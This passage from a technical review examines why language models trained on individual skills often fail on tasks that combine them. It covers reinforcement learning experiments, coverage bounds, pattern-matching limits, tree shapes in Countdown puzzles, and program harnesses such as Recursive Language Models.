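The original skills helped most in both cases, which suggests that atomic-only training can improve performance on composed problems when the skills are closely related to them. But each composed test had only 20 to 50 problems, so the gain from 5% to 20% is three to eight problems, and the other pair's unrounded gain of 7.5 points is two to four. Sun and colleagues also chose these two pairs because they had improved the most, so some of the improvement may be luck.

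The model also had not mastered every part. Training raised its accuracy on pattern counting from 6% to only 22%, and on polygon rotation from 13% to roughly 80%. Multiplying the final scores gives about 18%, close to the 20% it scored on the composed problems. The product is a crude estimate for skills that merge, but this pair provides no evidence of a composition gap.

Yuan and colleagues point out that Sun and colleagues' training never rewarded the model for combining skills. This plausibly explains the weak gains, but Yuan and colleagues' experiments don't show that training on composed problems would have produced larger ones. Learning to pass a string from one function to the next might be much easier than learning to see a geometry problem as a counting problem.

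### Does the model need composed examples first?

Yuan and colleagues' model needed no worked examples of pairs before reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got a different result with arithmetic on a circle of 11 numbers, where 10 + 2 gives 1. They replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that Qwen2.5 1.5B couldn't rely on ordinary arithmetic. In some problems the model had to find the result of several steps, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number.

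The composed problems chain several such questions together. In one, an unknown number times 5 is 5, so the number is 1. That answer plus a second unknown is 1, so the second unknown is 0. All the models were first trained on worked solutions to ordinary problems with two to five steps. For some models, this training also included solutions to two-part chains with one step in each part. All the models were then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts.

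The models that had seen two-part chains improved substantially on the longer ones. The others did not, although they had learned both kinds of question. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning could extend an ability to compose but did not create it, and they note the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

Another of their experiments shows that the length of the practice problems matters even when the steps are familiar. One set of models, which had learned to solve for the starting number by working backwards, scored 38.9% on problems with six to nine steps before reinforcement learning. Practice on problems with two to five steps, the lengths they already knew, lowered that score to 25.6%, while practice on six to nine steps raised it to 96.0%. The same models scored about 12% on problems that call for working forwards, and practice on the longer problems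 did not change that. The longer problems made a known method reliable over more steps but did not teach the models a better method for the other problems.

Kong and colleagues used string functions like Yuan and colleagues', but their model had already learned from worked solutions that combined three functions. They then gave it 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single functions or triples, and tested it on new combinations of four:

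| Training after the worked triples | Accuracy on four functions |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on triples | 42.6% |

Single-function practice helped here, although triples helped much more. A model that can already combine functions may still make many errors on each one, and a modest improvement on each greatly raises accuracy on a task that combines four. If errors were independent and equally common across functions, the rise from 4.8% to 14.8% would require accuracy per function to rise only from 47% to 62%. Training on triples again gave more practice in the same number of steps, since each triple contains three functions.

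In a more controlled test, Kong and colleagues removed 8 of the 24 functions from the reinforcement learning problems, along with every combination that used them. Accuracy fell on combinations with those functions. Putting the functions back as single-function problems did little for longer combinations, but putting them back inside combinations largely restored performance. The model seems to have needed practice at combining these particular functions, since it was still practising other combinations throughout.

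That is stricter than what Yuan and colleagues found, since their model reached 64% on pairs of functions it had never combined in training. The two results are compatible if a general ability to combine functions carries over to new ones but works better on functions the model has practised combining. The ability may also carry over less well as chains get longer, as it did in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

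Kong and colleagues found the same pattern for how results pass between steps. In a problem such as f(g(x), h(x)), the last function uses two earlier results. When reinforcement learning left out one such arrangement, accuracy dropped on new problems that used it. Training on shorter problems with that arrangement largely restored the accuracy.

The model also gained more from reinforcement learning when the worked solutions covered every function. Its accuracy on new triples then rose from 22% to 55%, compared with 15% to 36% when the solutions left out four functions, even though the reinforcement learning problems included all four. The model did best on new combinations when reinforcement learning used different combinations from the worked solutions, and worst when reinforcement learning only repeated some of the combinations in those solutions.

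### Making ordinary maths problems harder

Chaining problems together is also useful in reinforcement learning, where a model learns nothing from problems it always solves, and there are more of these as it improves. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 maths problems and found that within 50 steps, more than half of the problems were solved on every attempt. The share later settled at about 75%, leaving roughly 3,000 useful problems.

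They address this by joining problems so that one depends on another. In their example, the first problem is to find the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The values are 2 and 5, so the sum, called X in the combined problem, is 7. The second problem contains the number 1, which the combined problem replaces with Y, defined as 6 less than X. A solver now has to find X to get the second problem right. The final answer is still the second problem's original answer, so a program can still check it.

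The table shows the 4B model's percentage score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, and its average score across four competition-level tests.

| Training problems | AIME 2024 | Four-test average |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 23.3 | 16.6 |
| 12,000 pairs | 27.3 | 18.8 |
| 199,000 pairs | 30.5 | 20.2 |
| Original problems, then pairs | 33.0 | 23.5 |
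| Original problems, then pairs, then triples | 37.9 | 26.3 |

Larger models also benefited. The 14B model's AIME score rose from 34.4% to 44.5% with the full set of pairs, and the 30B model's rose from 25.2% to 46.4%. The 30B model's gain may be partly due to a weak baseline, since it did worse than the 14B model when both were trained on the original problems.

These gains don't show that the model improved by learning to combine skills. Chaining also makes problems harder, which restores the feedback lost when a model solves a problem on every attempt. In a separate check with a 1.5B model, the share of problems it solved on every attempt fell from 81.5% to 41.4% after chaining. Hard problems from another source might work nearly as well. Training on the same number of problems from SAND-Math gave a four-test average of 17.6%, 1.2 points below training on the 12,000 pairs.

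Training on ordinary problems also improved performance on chained ones. Xu and colleagues compared the 1.5B model with a version that had received further reinforcement learning on ordinary maths. The trained version scored 2.3 points higher on single problems and 6.6 points higher on pairs. If errors on the two problems were independent, an improvement of 2.3 points on each could raise accuracy on pairs by at most 4.6 points, so better accuracy on single problems probably explains most, but not all, of the gain. An ordinary maths problem already combines several steps, so this result is consistent with the failures of atomic-only training.

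### Why the results differ

Differences in the training tasks explain much of the disagreement. He and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues all found that reinforcement learning on separate skills did little for most composed tasks. When the training included composed tasks, the model usually got better at longer or new combinations. Kong and colleagues' gain from training on single functions fits this pattern because their model had already learned from worked solutions how to combine three functions.

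Yuan and colleagues' result conflicts with that of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, likely because their models differed in how often they succeeded at the start. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, the easiest combinations, and their model could already solve some of them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained directly on chains of three to five parts. A model that had never seen a two-part chain may have solved so few of these that nearly every group of eight attempts scored zero. If so, the worked two-part examples helped by making the first successes possible, and reinforcement learning on two-part chains might have done the same.

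Llama 3.1 8B is also more than five times the size of Qwen2.5 1.5B. Its original training text must have included a great deal of computer code, where one function often takes the output of another, so it had probably been trained on many examples of composition before Yuan and colleagues taught it their functions. To separate these explanations, researchers could test both models on two-part problems without worked examples, record how often each succeeds before training, and then see which improves.

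If a starting success rate above zero is necessary, the critics are partly right, because the model must sometimes combine skills before training can reinforce that behaviour. But a model that goes from rarely solving pairs of functions it has never practised together to solving 64% of them has gained a useful ability. Whether to call that a new skill or a more reliable old one depends partly on how "new skill" is defined.

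The clear successes all come from chaining skills rather than merging them. Their tasks have explicit steps, so the solver can finish one before starting the next or keep its result for later. Sun and colleagues tested merged skills but trained only on the parts, so it is still unknown whether reinforcement learning on merged problems would carry over to new ones. AIME scores improved after training on chained problems, which is encouraging because competition problems often require more than a fixed sequence of methods, but the gain may have come from practicing on harder problems.

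Apart from the maths problems and Countdown, these tasks also state which operations to use, whereas ARC solvers must infer them. The results are therefore better evidence about carrying out a combination than about recognising one from examples. For ARAOC, they suggest training on puzzles that combine Move and Copy, beginning with small grids and short moves. Llama 3 solved 5 of 100 such puzzles after fine-tuning on the two operations separately. If it had a 5% chance on every attempt, about a third of its groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success, enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

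## Why skill at the parts does not guarantee the whole

In most of the experiments so far, practicing single operations did little to improve a model's performance on tasks that combine them, even when the model became good at each one. He et al. explain this with a mathematical upper bound on how often a model can fail a composed task, which depends on its error rate on atomic tasks and how closely those tasks match the situations inside the composed one.

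### A bound on composed failures

A situation here is an operation together with its input. Inserting 3 into an empty tree is one situation, and inserting 3 into a tree that already holds 1 and 2 is another. The argument has four steps:

1. A model that makes no mistakes gets the right answer, so every failure contains a first mistake.
2. The chance of failure is therefore no more than the chance of a mistake at step one, plus the chance of a mistake at step two if step one was right, and so on to the last step.
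3. The chance of a mistake at each step depends on which situations arise there and how often the model errs in each.
4. The atomic training tasks contain those situations too, but perhaps in other proportions. If a situation is common in composed tasks and rare in atomic ones, the atomic error rate gives it too little weight. Multiplying that rate by the largest mismatch corrects for this.

The result is:

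```
composed failure rate  ≤  C × atomic error rate

                   average number of times a situation
C = the largest    arises in a composed task
    value of       -------------------------------------
                   that situation's share of the atomic
                   training tasks
```

C is the coverage factor, and the average includes only runs with no earlier mistake. Suppose a composed task has 20 steps, and the atomic tasks contain every situation in the same proportion as the composed task does. A situation that makes up a tenth of the steps then arises twice per task and makes up a tenth of the atomic data, so its ratio is 2/0.1 = 20. Every other situation has the same ratio, so C is 20. With an atomic error rate of 1%, the model fails at most 20% of the composed tasks, close to the 18% that independent errors would produce. C is at least the number of steps if the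 model can reach every step without a mistake, so longer tasks weaken the guarantee even with ideal data.

Now suppose one situation fills a fifth of the steps but only 1% of the atomic training data. It arises four times per task, and 4 divided by 0.01 is 400, so C is at least 400. The bound is then at least 400%, which is uninformative because a failure rate cannot exceed 100%. The actual failure rate could still be high, because a model could err every time in that situation and never anywhere else. Its atomic error rate would be 1%, but it would fail every composed task in which the situation affects the answer.

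He and colleagues give a similar example to prove that the bound can't be improved in general. A model has to insert the numbers 1 to 20 into a list, one at a time, and errs only when it inserts 20. If the atomic tasks contain each of the 20 insertions equally often, the model's atomic accuracy is 95% and its composed accuracy is zero. With longer lists, the atomic accuracy can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

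A high bound doesn't mean a model will fail. If the model in the second case errs 1% of the time in the underrepresented situation, as it does elsewhere, it should still complete about 82% of the tasks. The bound explains why high atomic accuracy doesn't guarantee success on the full task, but it doesn't show that poor coverage caused the failures in He and colleagues' experiments.

Coverage in those experiments was incomplete. The single insertions started from arrays of 5 to 10 items, but in a composed task that starts with 10 items and makes 10 insertions, the array has 19 items before the last insertion. The atomic training data contained no arrays of that size, so the bound doesn't apply. An evaluator can avoid this problem by measuring atomic accuracy on the states that composed tasks produce, because the proof works for any set of atomic tasks, whether or not the model trained on them.

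Yin and colleagues rewrote the atomic training examples to look more like the middle of a composed task. This comes closer to testing the explanation, though their prompts may also have helped.

### Branches that merge

In a chain, only one operation can come next, but when a task branches, several may be ready at once. With a segment tree, for example, the solver can start with either half. He and colleagues count the whole set of ready operations as the situation. An atomic task contains only one operation, so situations with several ready operations never appear in the atomic data. Even perfect accuracy on atomic tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can handle such situations.

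Atomic training can include the merge as a single operation that combines two given summaries. But it may include few pairs like those that two long branches produce, which would make the coverage factor large.

The missing choice may not matter much in practice. Either order is correct, so a model that always works from left to right turns the branching task into a chain. Whether a choice exists also depends on how the task is split up. The opening puzzle can be drawn either as a chain or with branches, so the guarantee would cover only one of those descriptions.

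### From the whole back to the parts

Skill transfers more easily from composed tasks to atomic ones than the reverse, because the first step of a composed task is itself an atomic task. If a wrong first step always spoils the final answer, a model that fails 10% of composed tasks gets the first step wrong at most 10% of the time, regardless of the number of steps. To extend the result to other atomic tasks, He and colleagues use a second coverage factor, which compares those tasks with the first steps of composed ones.

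This guarantee is useful only for models that already do well on composed tasks. A model that solves 64% of them could still get up to 36% of first steps wrong. The assumption that a first mistake makes the final answer wrong can also fail. If a model inserts the wrong number into an array and the next instruction is to delete the item at that position, the final array is still correct.

### Other work in the same prompt

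The bound on composed failures also assumes that, in a given situation, a model errs equally often whether the operation stands alone or is part of a longer task. He et al. acknowledge that this assumption makes their guarantee optimistic.

*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* shows that a model can do worse on tasks when they share a prompt than when it gets each one alone, even if the tasks are unrelated and it has nothing to combine. Claude Opus 5's accuracy on difficult science questions fell by about 7 percentage points when ten of them shared a prompt. The researchers measured this drop against fresh attempts at the same questions alone, so it can't be due to lucky answers when the questions were selected.

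The researchers attribute the loss in accuracy to shorter reasoning. As the number of tasks grew, the length of the reasoning on each one was typically divided by about the square root of that number, so each of ten tasks got around 29% of the reasoning it would have had alone. Reasoning shrank by a similar share on short and long tasks, but accuracy fell most on those that needed long reasoning. A model may therefore fail a composed task because it reasons less than usual when applying a familiar skill. The researchers didn't test tasks whose steps depend on each other, so it is unknown how much this matters for them.

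### Which combinations the training contained

Another explanation is that models succeed by matching patterns, and can do so only where the training data connect a new combination to one they have seen. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, make this idea precise. They trained small networks from scratch on inputs of three symbols. A random table turns the first two symbols into a hidden intermediate result, and a second random table turns that result and the third symbol into the output:

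```
A B E  →  K          C D E  →  K
A B G  →  M          C D G  →  ?
```

In the top line, "A B" and "C D" give the same output before E, which suggests that they are interchangeable. A learner that treats them as interchangeable can answer the last question with M. Chang and colleagues define coverage as the set of inputs that a learner can reach from its training examples through such substitutions. This differs from He and colleagues' coverage factor, which compares how often situations arise in atomic and composed tasks. A learner that relies only on substitution can't be reliable outside this set of reachable inputs, a limit called "the coverage principle" in an early title of the paper by Chang and colleagues.

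With 50 symbols, 5,000 training examples were enough to connect every test input to a training example through at least one shared context like E, but the networks needed about 20,000 to reach near-perfect accuracy. They learned faster and more reliably when several contexts supported a substitution. The data needed grew roughly as the number of symbols to the power 2.26, so doubling the symbols required almost five times as many examples.

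Substitution works badly when one symbol is used twice. If the second symbol is also a direct input to the second table, "A B" and "C D" are interchangeable only when B and D are the same. Networks trained on this version did not reach full accuracy in normal training, even when they saw most of the possible combinations. Training them to write the intermediate result first reduced the data they needed but did not fully solve the problem. An ARC-style rule would have this structure if an object's colour determined both where the object moves and what colour it becomes.

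Random tables contain few regularities for a learner to exploit, whereas moving a block follows a rule that applies to every grid. Chang and colleagues list regularities like this as a separate route to generalisation, so their result is a limit on one way of solving composed tasks, and a model might have others.

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found that apparent success at combining operations can come from a similar kind of matching. They trained small networks on sequences of string functions, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels, and tested them on new sequences. Some new sequences are equivalent to old ones. For example, finding the most frequent letter and then sorting gives the same result as sorting and then finding the most frequent letter.

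Networks trained only on final answers got 70% right when every test sequence had a counterpart like this in the training data, and 4% when none did. Checking for these counterparts extends Ma and Anand's check for programs with simpler equivalents, because a test sequence with no simpler equivalent can still match something in the training data.

The 4% figure depends on a broad definition of a counterpart, which links two sequences if they give the same output for as little as 1% of inputs. When Pruthi and colleagues raised this threshold to 95%, the networks solved 84% of the sequences without a counterpart. The researchers attribute this to other sequences that still gave the same output for a smaller share of inputs. The networks may have been reusing these partial similarities rather than recognising identical functions.

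Training on intermediate results made the networks much better at new sequences of familiar length. But they still did worse when functions appeared in positions that were rare in training. This agrees with He and colleagues' explanation, since a function's position affects which inputs it receives.

### The shape of the composition

The arrangement of the operations may matter too. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, the number puzzle that Yuan and colleagues also used. The puzzles had three or four numbers, and each solution was classified by the tree of its operations. The last operation in a balanced tree combines two subtrees of equal size, while an unbalanced tree has most of its earlier operations on one side.

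The table shows how often the models' four-number answers were correct, for answers whose last operation was a division.

| Shape | Example | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (A + B) ÷ (C + D) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Heavy on the left | (A ÷ B − C) ÷ D | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Heavy on the right | A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

The models also mastered balanced trees earlier in training. Park and colleagues had made the different patterns about equally common in the training data, so their frequency there can't explain the order, although their frequency in the models' original training might.

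The paper attributes the difficulty of right-heavy trees to planning ahead. To write 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24 from left to right, a model must commit to dividing 8 before it has written the bracket that makes this useful. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for balance. The gap between left-heavy and right-heavy division is 16 points in the smallest model but only 1 and 3 points in the other two, and with subtraction the 7B model did slightly better on right-heavy trees. Also, a model that reasons before it answers could work out the bracket first.

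These results complicate He and colleagues' account of branching. Atomic accuracy guarantees least on tasks with branches that merge, yet the balanced Countdown tree, which has two such branches, was the easiest shape. One reason is that it has two levels of operations instead of three. The segment trees on which atomic-only training failed were far larger, so their length may have mattered as much as their branches.

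Shape is unlikely to be a fixed limit on what models can combine. When Park and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, the models learned the shapes in a different order. Models trained with reinforcement learning could also produce patterns missing from their training. For example, a 1.5B model learned to use the pattern A ÷ B + C and its four-number extensions even after the researchers had removed all of them from its training.

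### Does the architecture set the limit?

Some researchers suspect that the network's architecture limits how many operations a model can combine. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. If each operation needs some of those layers, a model that must answer immediately will run out of them on a long enough chain of operations. Writing down intermediate results helps because the model can use them as input and start again at the first layer.

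Limited depth can't explain all the failures. In one of Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, three-layer networks trained on final answers got none of the new pairs of lookup tables right. When the researchers padded the sequences with steps that do nothing, the same kind of network became almost perfect. The padding gave the test sequences equivalents in the training data without changing the useful computation.

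Chang and colleagues found that the amount of data needed grew at about the same rate in transformers with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Mamba, a different type of network, also stayed within the range their theory predicts. This suggests that the data mattered more than the design, but both designs have a fixed number of layers, so the comparison can't rule out a limit they share.

These explanations can all be partly right. They differ in what should change composed accuracy when everything else stays the same:

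| Explanation | Change that should matter |
|---|---|
| Coverage of situations | Adding single-operation examples with inputs from the middle of composed tasks |
| Combinations seen in training | Showing the same intermediate results in more shared contexts |
| Shape | Rearranging the same number of operations from a balanced tree into an unbalanced one |
| Amount of reasoning | Adding an unrelated task to the prompt |
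| Architecture | Adding layers without adding training data |

### Letting a program do the combining

If unfamiliar situations cause the failures, a system that keeps every input familiar should handle longer tasks without being trained on them. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) tested this idea in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. A harness is the software around a language model that controls the input to each model call and what happens to the output.

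The main example is the Recursive Language Model (RLM), which stores a long text outside the prompt, as a variable in a Python program. A main model receives the question and writes code to inspect the text, cut it into pieces and send each piece to a fresh call of the same model. The code then collects the answers.

One task, OOLONG, lists thousands of questions and asks, for example, whether more of them are answered by a number or by a description. The main model can write a program that labels the questions in small batches, using a separate model call for each batch, and then counts the labels. If the text is eight times as long, the program makes about eight times as many calls, but the batches stay the same size.

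Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and tested it on longer ones. They compared the RLM with the model alone, with a harness that could run code but not make further model calls, and with Pi, a coding agent that can delegate work to helpers. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 on the long versions, before and after training on all six short tasks together.

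| Task | Times longer | Model alone | Code only | Pi | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding passages (MRCRv2) | 64 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.56 | 0.13 → 0.33 | 0.02 → 0.88 |
| Following links (GraphWalks) | 2–8 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.14 → 0.84 | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
| Mixed reading (LongBench-Pro) | 8 | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.26 → 0.40 |
| Counting labels (OOLONG) | 8 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.14 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.32 → 0.60 |
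| Finding pairs (OOLONG-Pairs) | 4 | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.10 → 0.34 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.18 → 0.75 |
| Choosing the best answer (Ada-LEval) | 16 | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.16 → 0.32 | 0.06 → 0.10 | 0.24 → 0.46 |

After training, the RLM scored highest on every task. It beat the model alone by a large margin on four of them, but its leads on LongBench-Pro and Ada-LEval could be due to chance because those tests had only 115 and 50 examples.

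In the code-only results, most of the improvement on GraphWalks came without dividing the work among model calls, because a short program can follow links in a graph of any size. Code alone did not help the model label questions, because that requires understanding language. In a separate run on OOLONG, the calls labelled 82% of the questions in long texts correctly before training and 84% afterwards, so training did little for the atomic skill and mainly taught the main model how to organise the work.

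After training to rank tweets by relevance to a query, the main model wrote almost the same program for conversations with chatbots. The program scored each document with a separate call, then sorted the scores.

These results fit the coverage explanation but don't isolate it, because the RLM also reads less text at a time than the model alone, makes many more calls, and leaves counting and sorting to code. Zhang and colleagues didn't check whether inputs like those in each call had appeared in the model's training. They treated an input as familiar if the model could handle it reliably, which comes close to assuming the explanation is true. A stricter test would keep the program and the amount of text fixed and vary only how much each piece resembles the training data.

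Combining labels by counting them also tolerates some errors. If 84% of the labels are right, the comparison between two categories may still be correct. In He and colleagues' tasks, one wrong insertion usually makes the answer wrong, so familiar inputs would remove the mismatch in the coverage factor, but accuracy would still fall as the tasks got longer.

### Where the program did not help

Using a harness doesn't by itself make the inputs familiar. In one OOLONG example, Pi used a helper to count the questions of each type in the whole file, and the helper returned 12 and 1. On a file eight times as long, Pi made the same two requests and got the same two numbers. The answer was right for the training file but wrong for the longer one. The main model's steps looked familiar in both cases, but each helper had to process the entire file.

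Training on short tasks also transferred weakly to eight harder benchmarks that needed other strategies. It raised Qwen3-30B's average score in the RLM from 15.3 to 22.3, about the same as the untrained model's 22.6 without a harness. The newer Qwen3.8-27B improved from 46.1 to 48.5. Zhang and colleagues got a larger gain, to 58.5, with RLM-27B, a version of Qwen3.8-27B they fine-tuned on synthetic tasks designed to teach suitable strategies for these benchmarks.

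The researchers' last experiment resembles a test of composition with an independence baseline. They joined tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time into groups of four, so that each correct answer unlocked the next task. If errors were independent, the model should have solved about 90% of the groups, or more, since it had two attempts at each task, but it solved 55.2%. Because the researchers chose tasks the model had done well on, 97.5% probably overstates its reliability, but hardly by enough to explain the difference.

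RLM-27B had been working through all four tasks in one growing record. A hint to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of the system lowered its score to 47.2%, but training on examples of this strategy raised it to 77.5%. The same training lowered the score of the original Qwen3.8-27B, which solved only 57.7% of the individual tasks, from 19.3% to 9.9% on the groups. Dividing the work helped only RLM-27B, which could already solve the individual tasks reliably, and only after it had learned how to pass them on.

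### Is the model still combining?

One could object that in these systems the program does the combining. It stores the intermediate results, repeats the calls and adds up the answers, while each model call handles one small piece. On this view, the systems' success doesn't show that a neural network can carry out a long composition by itself.

But the main model has to write the program. It decides how to divide the task, what to ask in each call and how to use the answers, which is close to choosing the graph of skills in He and colleagues' notation. The RLM scored 0.02 on the passage-finding task before training and 0.88 afterwards with the same software, so the improvement came from the model's choices. Zhang and colleagues had given it general advice on delegating work, but leaving this out made little difference except on the passage-finding task. Some of the credit for RLM-27B's results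 belongs to another model, Claude Opus 5.5, which proposed the strategies that RLM-27B learned.

As with the ARC entries that write programs, the model plans how to combine the operations and the computer carries out the plan. Testing the model with its harness shows what a deployed system can do. But explaining why GPT-4o failed to write out a correct ARC grid requires testing the model alone, because it had no program to hold the intermediate grid.
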